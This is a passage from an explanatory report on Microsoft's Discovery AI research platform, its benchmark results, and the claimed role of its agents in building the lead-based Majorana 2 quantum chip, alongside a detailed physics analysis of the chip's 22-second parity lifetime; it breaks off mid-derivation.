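In the second round, Discovery tried to raise the reduction potential because the model predicted about −2.0 volts for most candidates, below the target range of −1.2 to −0.3 volts. These predictions were off by about a volt. Discovery noticed that they disagreed with a measured value in the prompt and stopped using them to eliminate candidates. Cheng and colleagues call this "calibrated deference", meaning adjusting trust in a tool to the evidence. But the prompt gave the measured value as about 0.7 volts, apparently without its minus sign. Discovery was right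 to distrust the model, but this apparent error exaggerated the mismatch, which looked like 2.7 volts when it was really about 1.3.

Discovery also missed an error by the synthesis planner, whose two-step route to the phosphonate began with the wrong ring system. It instead criticized the route for possible side products and judged the phosphonate the easiest candidate to make. In the third round it generated six variants of the phosphonate and then recommended four compounds in all. Human chemists reviewed the four and chose to make the original phosphonate.

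The table compares the baseline with the two compounds the team made. Potentials are relative to the standard hydrogen electrode, a common reference point.

| | Baseline | Phosphonate | Sulfonate redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reduction potential | −1.60 V | −2.04 V | −2.00 V |
| Measured reduction potential | −0.762 V | −0.895 V | −0.854 V |
| Measured solubility, millimoles per liter | 500 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
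| Return current as a share of forward current | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The phosphonate's potential was 133 millivolts more negative than the baseline's, but the compound performed poorly in cyclic voltammetry, a test that sweeps the voltage down and back while recording the current. The current showed one peak as the compound took up electrons and two as it released them. The return peak nearest the forward one was only 18% as high, a sign of poor reversibility that none of the prediction tools could have forecast.

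The chemists gave Discovery images of the measurements with their own rough interpretation, and ran three analyses. Together, these suggested three possible causes: hydroxide from the alkaline solution was attacking the molecule, hydrogen atoms were moving to different positions on it, or potassium ions were pairing with the phosphonate. Discovery proposed nine experiments to tell these apart, and the chemists carried out the three it ranked highest. Changing the sweep speed 50-fold and the alkali concentration tenfold hardly affected the ratio of the two return peaks, which was evidence against a slow chemical reaction. Replacing potassium with lithium or sodium did change the ratio, as expected if ion pairing was the cause.

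All three analyses had recommended replacing the phosphonate with a sulfonate, which should bind potassium less strongly. The chemists made that compound. At low concentration it had a single return peak, and it kept 92 millivolts of the improvement over the baseline. This is the paper's best evidence of the agents' value, because their explanation led to a specific redesign that worked. The redesign was not surprising, though, since the baseline already had sulfonate groups and a chemist might well have gone back to them anyway.

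The new molecule is not clearly a better battery material. At 5 millimoles per liter a second return peak appeared, probably because the molecules were clumping, a risk that Discovery had flagged. Solubility was about a ninth of the baseline's. The solubility model had predicted a much smaller loss, although for neutral rather than alkaline solution. Energy per liter depends on both voltage and concentration. The test cell ran at 0.8 to 1.4 volts, so a gain of 0.09 volts adds less than a tenth to the energy stored per molecule. With both liquids at maximum concentration, the new one would store roughly an eighth as much energy per liter as the baseline. The new molecule did hold up well over time, losing about 0.4% of its capacity per day in a cell with the same liquid on both sides, compared with a published 0.74% for the baseline.

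The paper's main text reports no comparison with chemists working without the agents, so it doesn't establish how much time the agents saved. In its post, Microsoft credits the third round's success to the Bookshelf's record of failed candidates, and suggests that Discovery would probably have repeated the second round's failures without it. Neither the post nor the paper's main text describes a repeat of the third round without the record, which would have been needed to test that claim.

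### General release and the desktop app

Until the general release on 2 June 2026, Discovery was open only to approved customers in a limited number of countries. Organizations now pay for what they use, measured in units called User Messages, as the website schneider.im noted in July.

Microsoft released a preview of a Windows desktop app the same day, for people who want to try Discovery without setting up the cloud service. Users need only an account with GitHub Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Anyone can download the app from Microsoft's public GitHub repository, which also has a catalog of agents contributed by Microsoft and other organizations. Like the cloud version, the app includes the Discovery Engine and a Bookshelf, but it stores the Bookshelf locally and is designed for one person. Users can connect models from other companies. A researcher can develop an agent in the app and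 later adapt it for a team in the cloud.

The release announcement also listed several customers. The mining company BHP was using Discovery to look for better ways to extract copper from ore, and said the search would take months instead of years. Georgia Tech was using it to study whether the amino acid histidine could have formed before life began. Ginkgo Bioworks planned to let researchers design experiments in Discovery and send them straight to its automated laboratory. Most of this work was still in progress, and the announcement linked to published research only for the battery project.

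### Benchmark results

No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of Discovery by December 2026. Microsoft's platform card describes the company's own tests of whether the system refuses harmful requests and keeps to its sources. The card lists the measures used but gives no scores, and the tests did not assess whether Discovery's scientific conclusions were correct.

Microsoft later added a new mode to the desktop app, then tested the platform on a benchmark that others had designed. *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization* (2025) introduced the method behind the mode, CLIO, in which a language model devises its own approaches to a problem and changes course when its confidence is low. In that paper, CLIO raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the biology and medicine questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from about 8.6% to 22.4%. CLIO was an earlier form of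 the Discovery Engine.

The new test was *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a collection of long professional tasks developed with more than 250 industry experts. Microsoft ran Discovery on tasks from three scientific fields, with a five-hour limit per task, and compared the results with published scores for the best competing systems. Systems could earn partial credit on a task, so the scores are not the share of tasks completed.

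| Field | Discovery with CLIO | Best competitor in Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 61.6% | 57.2% (OpenAI's Codex) |
| Physical sciences | 75.2% | 66.6% (Anthropic's Claude Code) |
| Life sciences | 64.6% | 60.8% (OpenAI's Codex) |

Each lead is worth about one task or less if Microsoft's set was similar to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 19 tasks in health and medicine, 14 in physical sciences and 12 in life sciences, according to Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*. Discovery also tried several approaches to each task and switched between models, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of CLIO's reasoning method from that of using more models or computing.

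The comparison was soon out of date. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists a score of 75.8% across all 122 tasks in version 1.1, which Google DeepMind reported in November 2026. That average covers many fields outside science, so it isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's figures, but it is higher than Discovery's score in any of the three fields.

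## What the AI agents did for the quantum team

The fullest public account of how Microsoft's quantum team used Discovery is the news feature Microsoft published with the chip. It relies on interviews with Nayak and Zulfi Alam, the company's corporate vice president for quantum.

### The reported uses

| Task | Without agents | With agents | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a device's parameters and measuring its parity | A person needed weeks for each | An agent adjusts many voltages in parallel, runs continuously and builds a 3D map of the conditions | Cycle time fell "by orders of magnitude" |
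| Using nearly two decades of data | Records sat in separate stores and many formats, and staff interviewed specialists or read up on their fields | Agents search across the records, summarize them and suggest correlations | Time saved, no figure |
| Checking fabrication data | No description | An agent filtered the raw data and found an uncalibrated temperature sensor | One fault found |
| Managing fabrication | No description | Agents helped manage the manufacturing of the new device | None |
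| Choosing how much of an impurity to add to a crystal | Many experiments | Simulations pick out a likely target | "Ideally" a single experiment |

Only the first row has any measure of size, and even there the feature doesn't define a cycle or give the number of devices. In the most specific case, the temperature sensor, an agent combined physics, knowledge of the device and the team's own records to trace a disturbance in the fabrication data to the faulty reading. Finding such a fault could be very useful, but the feature doesn't say how many chips it had affected or whether more of them worked afterward.

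The impurity example is weaker. Some layers of the device need a small amount of another material to keep the atoms in place, but too much of it disturbs the crystal. Alam described in general terms how simulation can narrow the choice, without naming a material or a result. The prediction also comes from a physics simulation that an agent may set up and run, but people can do that too. Microsoft's team simulated hundreds of wires for its 2022 paper on the topological gap protocol, years before Discovery existed.

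Nayak said that when agents work with the old data, they may just gather and summarize information or may go as far as generating a hypothesis. Alam said that the agents make recommendations and scientists decide. Neither gave an example of a correlation that had led to a change in the chip.

### Tuning as a search over gate voltages

According to *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, the new device has three layers of gates. The first sets the density of electrons in the wires, which helps determine whether the wires can enter the topological phase. The second opens and closes the junctions between the wires and the quantum dots, and the third controls the dots that read the parity.

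These settings all have to be right at once, and they affect one another. Changing the voltage over a wire also shifts the energy levels of the dots next to it, so the dots' voltages have to change too. There are too many combinations to try them all. With ten values per gate, three gates have 1,000 combinations and ten gates have ten billion. At 0.1 seconds per reading, which is fast for a conventional conductance measurement, ten billion readings would take more than 30 years.

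Physicists therefore search in stages, starting with a coarse scan of a few gates and then looking more closely at the promising regions. The technical paper describes one such stage for a single wire:

1. The group varied the magnetic field, the voltage over the wire, the junctions at its ends and the voltages on the dots beside them. This produced a six-dimensional dataset.
2. For each combination of field, wire voltage and junction setting, software reduced the readings to one signal strength. It took the weakest signal over the settings of the far dot and then the strongest over those of the near dot. This favors states that give a signal whatever the wire's parity.
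3. The software kept the combinations of field and wire voltage at which the signal was more than 2.5 times the noise, at both ends of the wire, in at least seven of ten junction settings.
4. The surviving points formed regions in which the wire had a stable low-energy state at both ends. The group chose its settings for the parity measurement from there.

The favorable region of voltage settings is small. The group measured the parity at a wire voltage of −1.36513 volts. Between two scans several days apart, the region shifted by about 200 microvolts, so someone has to retune the device even after finding a good setting.

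This stage uses fixed thresholds and doesn't need a language model. An agent could still run it and decide what to do when the data look wrong, for example by widening a scan or identifying a possible broken gate. Alam said that the agent looks for "the lowest point where everything sort of works" and adjusts the voltages in parallel. That resembles numerical optimization, in which a program scores each setting and moves toward lower scores. Such methods are much older than language models. But Alam also said that the team had tried and failed to automate the measurements with earlier machine learning a few years before. The feature doesn't explain which steps the language model now performs and which ordinary software handles.

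A faster measurement method may also explain part of the gain. The technical paper introduces a radio-frequency tuning method, partly because it suits automation and can work on many qubits at once. It replaces the older conductance measurements, whose fine scans could take weeks. If Microsoft compared manual tuning by the old method with agent tuning by the new one, some of the "orders of magnitude" came from faster readings.

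### Credit for the new materials

Microsoft's product page and a caption in Nayak's blog post credit AI with helping to design the material stack, the layers that make up the chip. In a press briefing, Nayak called the change of materials "very much driven by simulations and agentic AI", according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft rolls our Majorana 2 and bets new materials accelerate quantum computing* (2026). These statements conflict with Microsoft's feature, which says the materials research predates such agents and credits them only with helping to manage the manufacturing. The feature also says the team needed years to overcome the drawbacks of lead and is using Discovery more extensively for future materials.

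The statements are easier to reconcile if the team chose lead first and agents later helped with other layers or the fabrication recipe. The dates fit this reading, since the technical paper cites work on growing lead on indium arsenide nanowires that Kanne and colleagues published in 2021, four years before Microsoft announced Discovery.

Even on this reading, AI wouldn't be the cause of the thousandfold gain. Besides changing the superconductor to lead, the group put the semiconductor layers on gallium antimonide and added some antimony to the layer that holds the electrons. According to the technical paper, the group made these two semiconductor changes to enlarge the topological gap, and they have only a secondary effect on the stray quasiparticles that limit the parity lifetime. The paper attributes the longer lifetime to lead, so even if agents had designed every other layer, they would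 have had little to do with the 20-second result.

The technical paper's main text does not mention AI, so the group's physical explanation of the result is complete without it. The omission is weak evidence about whether the laboratory used AI, because physicists often leave the software that ran their instruments out of a paper. Agents may well have done useful work on this device.

The press coverage mostly lost these distinctions, and Microsoft's wording encouraged that. The subheading of its feature says that the chip became 1,000 times more reliable "with the help of" Discovery's agents. Computer Weekly wrote that Discovery had enabled the team to improve its qubits. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft says its Majorana 2 chip was built using AI* also said that AI had helped deliver huge performance gains. Maine Mirror's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut* left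 the word "help" out of its headline but kept it in its summary. The Next Web put the subheading "How agentic AI built a better chip" above a passage that named lead as the key change and said the metal's drawbacks had taken years to overcome. Neowin's *Microsoft unveils Majorana 2 quantum chip, accelerating commercial timeline to 2029* said that agentic AI had finally helped the team overcome those drawbacks, a claim that isn't in Microsoft's feature.

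There is a stronger case for crediting the measurement agent than the materials, and *The Quantum Insider's AI-Powered Quantum* also says some of the most significant gains are in experimental work. Microsoft hasn't published an experiment on that agent, but other groups have tested similar systems.

### Language-model agents on other quantum chips

The most direct comparison between an agent and a person comes from Beijing, where Xu, Han and colleagues used an agent to calibrate a chip with 112 superconducting qubits (*Vibe Calibration*, 2026). These qubits are small circuits controlled by microwave pulses, and each needs its own pulse frequency, pulse strength and readout settings. The agent combined Anthropic's Claude Code software with a version of the Chinese language model Qwen that the team had trained on records of earlier calibrations.

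The team taught the agent in three phases. On a chip with one qubit, an expert reviewed every step, and the language model turned the successful procedures into written "skills". On a 16-qubit chip, the agent worked alone but called an expert when it met an unfamiliar error, and the team added each solution to the skills. The agent then moved to the 112-qubit chip. Each skill is a decision tree with a test at every step. For example, the agent may store a value only if the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data. If a later result contradicts an earlier one, the agent goes back to an earlier step.

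| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 16 randomly chosen qubits | 3.8 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time for the whole chip | 18 to 24 hours (estimate) | 4.7 hours |
| Qubits with a valid relaxation time | 112 of 112 | 108 of 112 |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing time | 110 of 112 | 102 of 112 |
| Median relaxation time | 95.7 microseconds | 96.2 microseconds |
| Median dephasing time | 14.4 microseconds | 7.9 microseconds |

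The relaxation time is how long a qubit takes to decay from 1 to 0, and the dephasing time is how long it keeps its phase. On the 16 qubits, the agent was about six times faster than the one expert in the comparison, and the two agreed on the settings for 14 of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the agent's speed to its working without breaks and diagnosing problems in under a second. The 4.7 hours include some reconnecting of cables by hand but not the experts' time in the first two phases.

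The agent didn't improve the qubits. The median relaxation time was practically the same, as expected, since it depends mainly on the chip. The dephasing time was shorter with the agent because it stopped tuning near the point where magnetic noise affects each qubit least, whereas the expert reached that point. Tuning can therefore change a measured lifetime, in this case by a factor of about two. In Microsoft's aluminum tetron, the X lifetime varied between 2 and 14.5 microseconds depending on the settings, but both effects are far smaller than a factor of 1,000.

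Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found agents useful but slow. In *Case Study*, published jointly with OpenAI, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose agent running GPT-5.6 Sol control of a chip that nobody had measured before. The chip had six superconducting qubits, four with fixed frequencies and two with adjustable ones. The agent found the readout frequencies of all six, then worked through 40 standard measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits. The researchers stepped in to improve only four of those measurements.

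The agent had more trouble with an adjustable qubit, whose signal was faint over much of the range. It first gave up on a good fit and later accepted an inadequate scan. A researcher had to suggest wider scans and better settings, and to point out that the signal had probably left the scanned range. The agent then completed the remaining calibrations and supervised an automated loop of 200 measurements overnight.

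In the MIT group's experience, agents take longer than experienced researchers even when they succeed, because they follow wrong leads or miss an obvious physical cause. This is anecdotal, as Yankelevich and colleagues didn't time the agents. An expert needs about a day for a set of fixed qubits and about a week for adjustable ones. The agents still save researchers time by working at night or while the researchers do other tasks. More agents wouldn't speed up work on a single chip, because the measurements run one after another and each can take minutes.

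The two groups' results are compatible. The Beijing agent followed procedures that experts had refined on a similar chip, and it could measure groups of qubits in parallel. The MIT agent also worked from written skills, which took months to develop, but it was exploring a new chip through a general-purpose tool. Microsoft's task seems closer to MIT's, since its physicists were tuning a new kind of device whose correct behavior is disputed. But a team that tunes many similar tetrons could refine its procedures as the Beijing group did.

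An earlier system, k-agents, had roughly matched human efficiency. *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it divides the work among several language-model agents. One breaks a written procedure into stages, others turn each instruction into code, and others inspect the resulting plots. The system continues, repeats a stage or goes back depending on their reports.

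The hardest test was to find a pulse frequency and strength that would entangle two qubits. Cao and colleagues wrote down how a physicist searches, which is to make the pulse stronger or move its frequency closer to that of the qubits after a success, and to do the opposite after a failure. The agents found settings that worked in three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments. The language models cost less than $5. The agents were slower than people at inspecting plots but faster at writing code, so the group judged the overall efficiency comparable. The agents then prepared an entangled state of three qubits. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026), Li, Miller and colleagues also had a language model repeat a published qubit measurement, with tools it wrote as needed.

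Reading plots was still a weakness for AI models in early 2026. *QCalEval* (2026) tested models on 243 samples from 22 families of calibration experiments. Without worked examples, the best general-purpose model had a mean score of 72.3, and a model that NVIDIA had trained for the task scored 74.7. The leading closed models did substantially better with examples, and NVIDIA has since released a successor to its model that makes much better use of them. The MIT group's agents also improved at visual analysis with each more advanced model.

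### Machine learning on gate-controlled devices

Microsoft's tetrons are more like quantum dots than like the circuits in Beijing and at MIT, because operators have to form both tetrons and quantum dots by choosing gate voltages. Researchers have automated this kind of tuning for years without language models. *Machine learning enables completely automatic tuning of a quantum device* (2020) reported tuning faster than human experts, and *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit* (2024) reported turning a switched-off device into a controllable qubit.

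*Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control* (Carlsson, Saez-Mollejo et al., 2025) describes the search in detail. The device holds electric charges in two neighboring quantum dots and stores information in the charges' spins. First, a neural network marks the places on a map of two gate voltages where a charge can hop from one dot to the other. At each place, the program tries up to 40 combinations of three further voltages, in an order that avoids large jumps. It sends voltage pulses through the device and checks for a signal that depends on the spins, then for the oscillations of a working qubit. If it finds a promising setting but no qubit, it tries up to 20 more settings nearby.

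The program searched 26 places and found qubits at 12 of them in under 17 hours, with a median tuning time of about 15 minutes. The whole run averaged up to 85 minutes per qubit found, partly because it included the 14 places where the search failed. People had already formed the two dots and chosen the voltage ranges, so going from a new chip to a qubit would take longer than 15 minutes.

The closest published case to Microsoft's physics is a device with two quantum dots and a short piece of semiconductor and superconductor between them. It is the smallest version of Kitaev's row of sites. At one setting, called the sweet spot, a Majorana mode should appear on each dot. These are called "poor man's" Majorana modes because a two-site chain has no topological protection and the modes exist only while the voltages are exactly right.

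van Driel, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Autonomous Control of Minimal Kitaev Chains*, trained a program to find that setting. Two processes connect the dots. A single electron can move from one to the other, at a rate $t$, or an electron pair from the superconductor can split between them, at a rate $\Delta$ (here a rate and not the superconducting gap). At the sweet spot the two rates are equal, so the program tries to bring

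$$\frac{t-\Delta}{t+\Delta}$$

to zero. A neural network estimates this ratio from a conductance map, and the program changes the voltage on the middle section accordingly, takes a new map and repeats.

The group trained the network on 6,000 simulated maps and then on 75 measured ones from a flat device. It used the network on a nanowire device whose data were not part of the training. The program came within 1.5 millivolts of a known sweet spot in 67.6% of attempts and within 4.5 millivolts in 80.9%, and typically took 45 minutes or less.

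Earlier machine learning could tune a Majorana device, although a much simpler one than a tetron. The final search adjusted one main voltage, and van Driel and colleagues already knew where the sweet spots were, so they could check the answer. Microsoft's team had hundreds of parameters and no agreed way to tell whether a tuned wire is topological. An agent that searches for the signals of Majorana zero modes can also find Andreev bound states that produce similar signals, and a faster search doesn't solve that problem.

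### Separating the agents' share

The published experiments make Microsoft's claim about tuning plausible but don't confirm the size of the speedup. "Orders of magnitude" should mean at least a hundredfold, which would cut three weeks of continuous work to about five hours. Automated runs of that length are common in the published work. But three calendar weeks of manual tuning include nights and weekends when nobody is working. A machine running day and night works about four times as many hours a week as a person on a 40-hour week, so some of the speedup would come from longer hours rather than from AI.

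*Rapid Autotuning of a SiGe Quantum Dot into the Single-Electron Regime* (Roux, Rivard and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate the contributions. The researchers used a neural network to tune a quantum dot until it held a single electron, and timed the measurements, decisions and data saving separately over 19 runs. They first took measurements at the speed that control by a laboratory computer would allow. They then used the instruments' own processors to change the voltages faster, and cut the averaging time per point from 16.6 to 0.5 milliseconds. Average measurement time fell from 1,471 to 150 seconds, a 9.8-fold speedup. Total time fell only from 2,301 to 1,062 seconds, a 2.2-fold speedup, because the program still took about as long as before to decide what to do.

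The general rule is that if one part of a process takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.64$ and $s = 9.8$, this gives about 2.4, close to what the group measured. For a hundredfold gain, the steps that don't get faster can account for at most 1% of the original time. If Microsoft's figure covers the whole cycle, nearly every step must have become faster. If it covers only part of the cycle, the gain for the team was smaller.

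Failed runs also add to the average tuning time. Roux and colleagues found that noise reduced the success rate to 58% with the shortest readings, and that retraining the network on noisy data raised it to 95%. If the team notices each failure and starts again, the average time per tuned device is the time per run divided by the success rate. At 1,062 seconds per run, that is about 1,830 seconds with the original network and 1,120 with the retrained one. The slow version took 2,301 seconds and succeeded every time, so a 58% success rate would have reduced the speedup from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.3.

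To test an agent fairly, Microsoft would give the same set of tetrons, in random order, to an expert, a conventional optimization program and the agent. All three would use the same radio-frequency measurements and the same definition of success, fixed in advance. The team would report the time per device, the share of devices tuned successfully and the hours of human help, including time spent preparing the agent. It could then measure the contribution of agentic AI by comparing the agent with the conventional program, and that of the instruments by comparing old and new readings. Neither Microsoft's feature nor the technical paper includes any of these figures.

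To judge the agents' work on the temperature sensor, readers would need to know the share of working chips before and after the repair, and whether a routine calibration check would have caught the fault. To judge the search through old data, they would need a list of the agents' suggestions and the number that later experiments confirmed.

For the materials, the team would need a dated record of who or what proposed each layer, which alternatives it simulated and what happened when it grew them. *zenDot* (2026) is a small example of such a record. A language model received a design goal, one quantity it could change, the limits on that quantity and a maximum number of simulations. It completed 18 rounds of design over three tasks, each checked by a physics simulation. In the third task, it changed the length of a gate between two quantum dots and rebuilt the simulated device each time, which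 produced a small improvement. Others can assess this AI-assisted design because the change, its origin and its effect are all on record.

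## June 2026: the lead-based chip and the 20-second measurement

Microsoft has published far more about the changes to its chip than about the agents' part in them. Its technical paper, *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, describes each new layer, the reason for it and the tests the team ran. The main result, a parity lifetime of 22 seconds, comes from one wire of one tetron.

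### The new materials

| Part of the chip | Aluminum devices | Lead device | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Aluminum | Lead, 10 nanometers thick | Larger superconducting gap |
| Substrate (the crystal beneath the other layers) | Indium phosphide | Gallium antimonide | Fewer crystal defects, wider choice of layers |
| Quantum well (the layer that holds the electrons) | Indium arsenide | 6 nanometers of indium arsenide and 2 of indium arsenide antimonide | Stronger spin-orbit coupling |

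The semiconductor gets its superconducting gap from the metal above it, because the electrons in the well spread partly into the metal. With no magnetic field, Microsoft Quantum measured an induced gap of 400 µeV under a wide lead film and about 570 µeV in a narrow wire. Aluminum could not have produced either gap, because an induced gap can't exceed the superconductor's own, which is about 300 µeV in aluminum.

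A larger induced gap has a cost, which a formula used by Stanescu and Tewari makes clear:

$$\Delta_{\rm ind} = \frac{\gamma\,\Delta_0}{\gamma+\Delta_0}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the superconductor's gap and $\gamma$ is the strength of the coupling between metal and semiconductor. In the same model, a fraction $\Delta_0/(\gamma+\Delta_0)$ of each electron's state stays in the semiconductor. If $\gamma$ equals $\Delta_0$, the induced gap is half the superconductor's gap, and half of the state stays in the semiconductor. Stronger coupling enlarges the gap but moves more of the electron into the metal. That weakens the semiconductor's spin-orbit coupling and its strong response to a magnetic field, both of which the topological phase needs. Microsoft's team therefore adjusted the thickness and composition of the barrier between the lead and the well to balance these effects.

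The substrate matters because a crystal layer grows well only if its atoms have nearly the same spacing as those beneath it. Gallium antimonide's atomic spacing closely matches that of the new chip's layers, so they grow with far fewer extended defects. It also allows a wider choice of energy steps between layers, which makes stronger spin-orbit coupling possible than with indium phosphide.

The antimony in the well further strengthens the spin-orbit coupling. In an ordinary superconductor, the two electrons of a pair have opposite spins, but a strong magnetic field turns the spins the same way. Spin-orbit coupling tilts the spins of electrons moving left and right in opposite directions, so they can still pair. Stronger coupling therefore helps keep the topological gap open.

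The team also tested the new layers for disorder, which can destroy the topological phase. Electron mobility, a measure of how freely electrons move, exceeded 350,000 cm²/Vs. *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron* reports that mobility in the aluminum tetron's material typically exceeded 60,000 cm²/Vs. But the new figure comes from a specially made buried well, which is better protected from the surface than the well in a working device, so the comparison may overstate the new material's advantage.

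A more direct test used 14 lead-covered wires, 1.25 or 3 micrometers long. The team used the drop in non-local conductance with length to estimate the localization length, the distance over which disorder confines an electron's state. It was more than 1 micrometer in the relevant setting. Microsoft Quantum compared this with about 0.1 micrometers, the shortest coherence length it expects in a perfectly clean wire, and concluded that the topological phase should survive the disorder. However, the tetron's wires are 3.5 micrometers long, so they could still span about three localization lengths.

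### The topological gap

The team used its topological gap protocol, whose reliability is disputed, to estimate a topological gap of about 70 µeV, compared with about 30 µeV in the aluminum devices. Both figures describe the top fifth of the readings, so a typical point has a smaller gap. The range of voltages and magnetic fields that passed the protocol was more than twice as large as before. Within that range, zero-bias peaks at both ends of the wire persisted across more than 0.5 tesla.

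The topological gap grew by a factor of 2.3 and the superconducting gap by 4.3. They don't necessarily grow in proportion because the topological gap also depends on disorder, spin-orbit coupling and the magnetic field. A larger induced gap raises the field at which the wire can enter the topological phase. The team took its main tuning data on the lead tetron at 3.8 tesla, compared with 2.3 tesla for its earlier measurements of the aluminum tetron.

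The published 70 µeV result comes from a separate test wire, 3 micrometers long. In the aluminum experiment, the team ran the protocol on both wires of the same tetron it later measured. It reports no such result for the lead tetron, so the link between the 70 µeV gap and the 22-second lifetime depends on the test wire and the lead tetron being made of the same materials.

### The radio-frequency tuning method

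Before measuring a lifetime, the team had to find settings at which the wire has a state near zero energy at both ends. The protocol can find these settings only if current can flow through the device and the superconductor is connected to ground. Two of the four tetrons in the new device are "floating", meaning they are not connected to ground. The new radio-frequency method requires neither condition, so it also works on floating tetrons.

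The method uses a quantum dot at each end of the wire. One dot, the injector, adds an electron to the wire or removes one, which switches the wire's parity. The other, the readout dot, detects whether the switch has changed the wire's energy:

1. The team sweeps the voltage on the readout dot until an electron can move between the dot and the wire at no cost in energy. At this point the dot's capacitance peaks, and a radio-frequency circuit detects the peak.
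2. At each step of the sweep, the team changes the voltage on the injector dot to set the wire's parity, and records the signal for both parities.
3. It compares the positions of the two peaks. If parity affects the wire's energy, the peaks are apart.
4. It repeats the measurement at other wire voltages and then swaps the roles of the dots.

The distance between the peaks gives the splitting. Suppose the wire's energy is $+E_M$ for one parity and $-E_M$ for the other. An electron that moves from the dot into the wire flips the parity, so it changes the wire's energy by $2E_M$, upward in one case and downward in the other. The dot's own energy, $\delta$, has to make up the difference. One peak is therefore at $\delta = 2E_M$ and the other at $\delta = -2E_M$, which gives

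$$E_M = \frac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{4}.$$

If $E_M$ is 1 µeV, the peaks are 4 µeV apart. According to the team's simulations, a change of one millivolt on the dot's gate shifts its energy by 450 µeV, so the peaks are only about 9 microvolts apart in gate voltage. The voltage source's step size limits the precision to about 1 µeV, even after averaging over as many as 15 peaks. Conductance measurements are much coarser because, at 50 millikelvin, heat alone broadens a conductance peak to a half-width of about 7.6 µeV.

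$E_M$ was at or below this 1 µeV limit throughout the region the team chose for its parity measurement. Microsoft Quantum says this is smaller than typical values in its aluminum devices. But it had estimated 0.1 to 0.3 µeV for the aluminum tetron from the X lifetime, so an upper limit of 1 µeV doesn't show that the splitting has fallen.

Overlapping peaks can mean that a single state with almost zero energy extends along the whole wire, as Majorana zero modes would, but they can also mean that the readout dot is detecting a local state that an electron arriving at the far end doesn't affect. Microsoft Quantum itself expects the effect of parity to nearly vanish in two kinds of non-topological wire, except at finely tuned settings. At some wire voltages outside the chosen region, the peaks did separate, which is better evidence of a state that reaches both ends. The team presents the method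 as a way to find good settings, for use alongside the protocol.

### The 22-second measurement

To read the wire's parity, the team connected both ends of the wire to a quantum dot 3.2 micrometers long, forming a loop like those in the aluminum experiments. The signal depends on the magnetic flux through the loop and on the dot's voltage. The team could find the right values in the aluminum devices by looking for spontaneous jumps, but these were so rare in the lead device that the team would have had to wait many seconds at every setting.

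The team instead caused the jumps itself, using a dot outside the loop to push an electron in and pull it out again 500 times a second. At some values of the flux, the capacitance jumped in step with these pulses, and at values in between it did not. The pattern repeated every 1.3 ± 0.3 millitesla, compared with a prediction of 1.0 ± 0.3 from the area of the loop. This is good evidence that the circuit was measuring parity, because the team controlled when the parity changed.

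It then switched the pulses off and recorded the capacitance, averaging over 200 milliseconds for each point. Software assigned each point to one of two levels. To avoid counting noise as a jump, it registered a change only when the signal had gone three quarters of the way to the other level. Nine recordings contained 324 intervals between jumps, and their lengths fit an exponential distribution with an average of 22 ± 1 seconds.

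An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the statistical error should be about

$$\frac{22\ \text{s}}{\sqrt{324}} = \frac{22\ \text{s}}{18} \approx 1.2\ \text{s},$$

which agrees with the reported uncertainty. The intervals add up to about two hours of data, all from one wire with its main gate voltage held within 10 microvolts. The error of one second therefore covers chance variation in those two hours. It doesn't indicate how much the lifetime would differ in another wire or on another chip.

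This distribution predicts the minute-long intervals in Microsoft's announcement. The chance that an interval exceeds 60 seconds is $e^{-60/22}$, or about 6.5%, so about 21 of the 324 intervals should be that long. About a fifth should end within five seconds. The exponential shape also suggests that the flips occurred independently at a steady average rate. If bursts of radiation had caused most of them, many short intervals would have occurred close together.

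The best aluminum lifetime was 12.4 milliseconds, so the improvement is

$$\frac{22}{0.0124} \approx 1{,}770.$$

The Z parity lifetime is about 11,000 times the 2.0 milliseconds of the earlier single-wire device, so Microsoft's claim of a thousandfold improvement understates the increase. But the lifetimes of the two aluminum devices differ sixfold, so the choice of superconductor isn't the only thing that affects the lifetime.

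A Z reading can now take longer without much risk of a flip, so the team could average away more noise. During a 50-microsecond reading, the chance of a flip was about 0.4% in the aluminum tetron and would be about two in a million in the lead one. The team did not report how often a single reading of the lead device gives the wrong answer.

Microsoft Quantum also compares the lifetime with an operation time of one microsecond, which would fit about $2 \times 10^7$ operations into 20 seconds. The faster recordings in this experiment averaged over 10-microsecond windows, which would allow about two million readings per lifetime. PostQuantum's *Microsoft's Majorana 2 Chip Achieves 20-Second Parity Lifetime* (2026) points out that the comparison assumes operating the qubit doesn't create extra quasiparticles. The team measured the lifetime while only monitoring the wire.

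Qubits with a 22-second lifetime would still need error correction. On a chip with a million of them, the size Microsoft has said it is aiming for, a parity flip would occur about every 22 microseconds.

### Why the parity lasted longer

Microsoft Quantum attributes the improvement to a lower density of quasiparticles, for two reasons. The first is that breaking an electron pair takes at least 2,600 µeV in lead, compared with 600 µeV in aluminum. Stray microwave radiation between the corresponding frequencies, about 145 and 630 gigahertz, can therefore break pairs in aluminum but not in lead.

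The second reason is that quasiparticles should disappear faster in lead than in aluminum. Two quasiparticles can recombine into a pair and release their energy as a phonon, a vibration of the crystal. Recombination is more likely in lead because its electrons interact more strongly with phonons.

A simple model shows how large the combined effect would have to be. If radiation creates quasiparticles at a rate $g$ and they disappear only by meeting each other, their density $n$ settles where creation balances recombination:

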